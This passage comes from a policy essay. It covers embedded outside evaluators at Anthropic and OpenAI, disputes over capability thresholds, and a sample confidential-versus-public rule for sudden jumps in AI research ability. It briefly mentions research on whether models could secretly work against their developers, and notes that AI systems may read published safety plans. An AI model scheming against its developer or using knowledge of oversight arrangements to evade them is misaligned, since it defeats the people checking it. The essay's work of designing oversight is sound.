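Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders object when a company says that it hasn't reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on the acceleration and Anthropic's policy and thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating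 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Honest people can disagree about a result close to a threshold, so none of this is evidence that Anthropic manipulated its tests. But outsiders would find manipulation hard to detect, so the lack of a known example is only slightly reassuring. Evaluators who can see the training data and run their own tests would have a better chance of detecting it.

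Adversaries might also time an attack to the plan. If a company promises to announce when a model reaches a dangerous level, thieves can learn from the announcement when the model's weights have become more valuable. OpenAI still had many Astra workloads to move to more secure systems 11 days after its first warning about the model. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to exploit this. Still, the cases don't rule out the risk, because asteroids and viruses can't use a published plan and the AI rules have been tested only a few times. A company could reasonably secure a model before announcing what it can do, as long as its plan limits the delay to days. It should also keep duty rosters and the dates of system moves private.

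AI systems may read a published plan, so developers should assume they will and keep private any detail that is useful only if AI systems don't know it.

### Checking what outsiders can't read

Someone without a stake in the result should check whatever a company withholds. Regulators can do this where the law allows it, as it does for bank regulators and, to a lesser extent, the EU's AI Office. A cryptographic fingerprint can show later that a company hasn't rewritten a confidential document, but not that the document was accurate. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei pledged a more ambitious check called embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Altman promised the same month to match it.

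The companies were less willing at first to let the evaluators publish freely. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks but also make it harder for one evaluator to notice sudden improvements in two companies' models at the same time.

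On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

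METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (how their internal parts fit together). The restriction on architecture matters most for a sudden capability jump. If a new design made a model far better, METR could see the improvement in the test results but might have to rely on Anthropic to explain the cause. Knowing the cause helps predict whether the next model is likely to improve as much.

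Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although the company may redact their reports. SecureBio began at the lowest level with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. An evaluator that needs approval to publish can still help Anthropic find mistakes, but the public can't treat its silence as evidence that there are no problems.

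OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. The agreements differ:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
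- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside the models. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings.

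Zvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most serious omission for a contingency plan, because outsiders need to know whether the company has met a trigger and how it responded. The limit on Transluce is also a problem, since a sudden jump would probably appear first in an internal model.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had skipped a test, Apollo might have to find evidence of that itself. It may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. According to Zvi, three safety researchers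 whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators with confidential access will criticise a company in public. For its work on Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. That work came before the embedded programme, and it is better evidence of how METR will act than of how newer evaluators will.

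The companies still choose who evaluates them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such ties. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer for the work.

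Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material (METR, 2026). Each additional organisation that holds a company's secrets still adds some risk, which is an argument for letting evaluators read them at the company instead of taking copies away.

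### One rule, divided

The following invented rule applies when a model's ability to do AI research suddenly jumps, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

| Part | Public | Confidential, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In three months, the company's models improve on its AI research tests by as much as in the previous year | Nothing |
| Evidence | Test dates, number of tasks and scoring method, published in advance; the overall result within 14 days of meeting the trigger | Tasks and answers, until the company retires them; causes of the improvement, for one year |
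| Response | Stop using the new model for AI research immediately; tell the government and the embedded evaluators within 24 hours, and the public within 14 days | Where the weights are and the order in which systems shut down, until the company changes them |
| Authority | The suspension is automatic; the chief executive and a board committee must both agree to end it | Passwords, telephone numbers and duty rosters, which the company changes regularly |
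| Weaknesses | The kinds of failure the company has considered, and whether its latest drill succeeded | Specific faults, until the company fixes them; evaluators publish the number of overdue repairs |

The suspension is automatic because executives might argue for days about an ambiguous result. Gruetzemacher recommends similar "circuit-breakers" for accidental losses of control and compares them to the trading halts that stop a falling stock market. Circuit-breakers suit measures that are easy to reverse after a false alarm. More drastic measures, such as shutting down a data centre that other people depend on, should need a named person's approval.

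Suppose the company meets the trigger on 1 March. It suspends the model that day, and the government and the evaluators know by the next day. The evaluators check the scores against the confidential tasks while the company secures the weights. On 15 March, the company announces that its models have improved as much in three months as in the previous year. Alongside the announcement, the evaluators say whether the confidential evidence supports this figure and, if not, whether the true figure is probably higher or lower. Readers then know which way the redactions affected the result without learning how the company trained the model.

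The 14-day delay is a compromise. If a competitor's models were also doubling in capability every month, they would become about 38 per cent more capable during the delay (2 to the power of 14/30), while the public knew nothing of the first company's jump. If the company waited for the next quarterly report, those models could become eight times as capable. Announcing the result on the first day would avoid either delay, but the weights might not yet be secure and the result might be a mistake.

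A company could try to avoid the rule by postponing a test or replacing hard tasks with easier ones. Anyone could spot a postponement by checking the published test dates. The evaluators would have to catch a change of tasks, so they should be able to inspect every version of the test. Rivals would still learn on 15 March that such a jump was possible, and some might work faster as a result.
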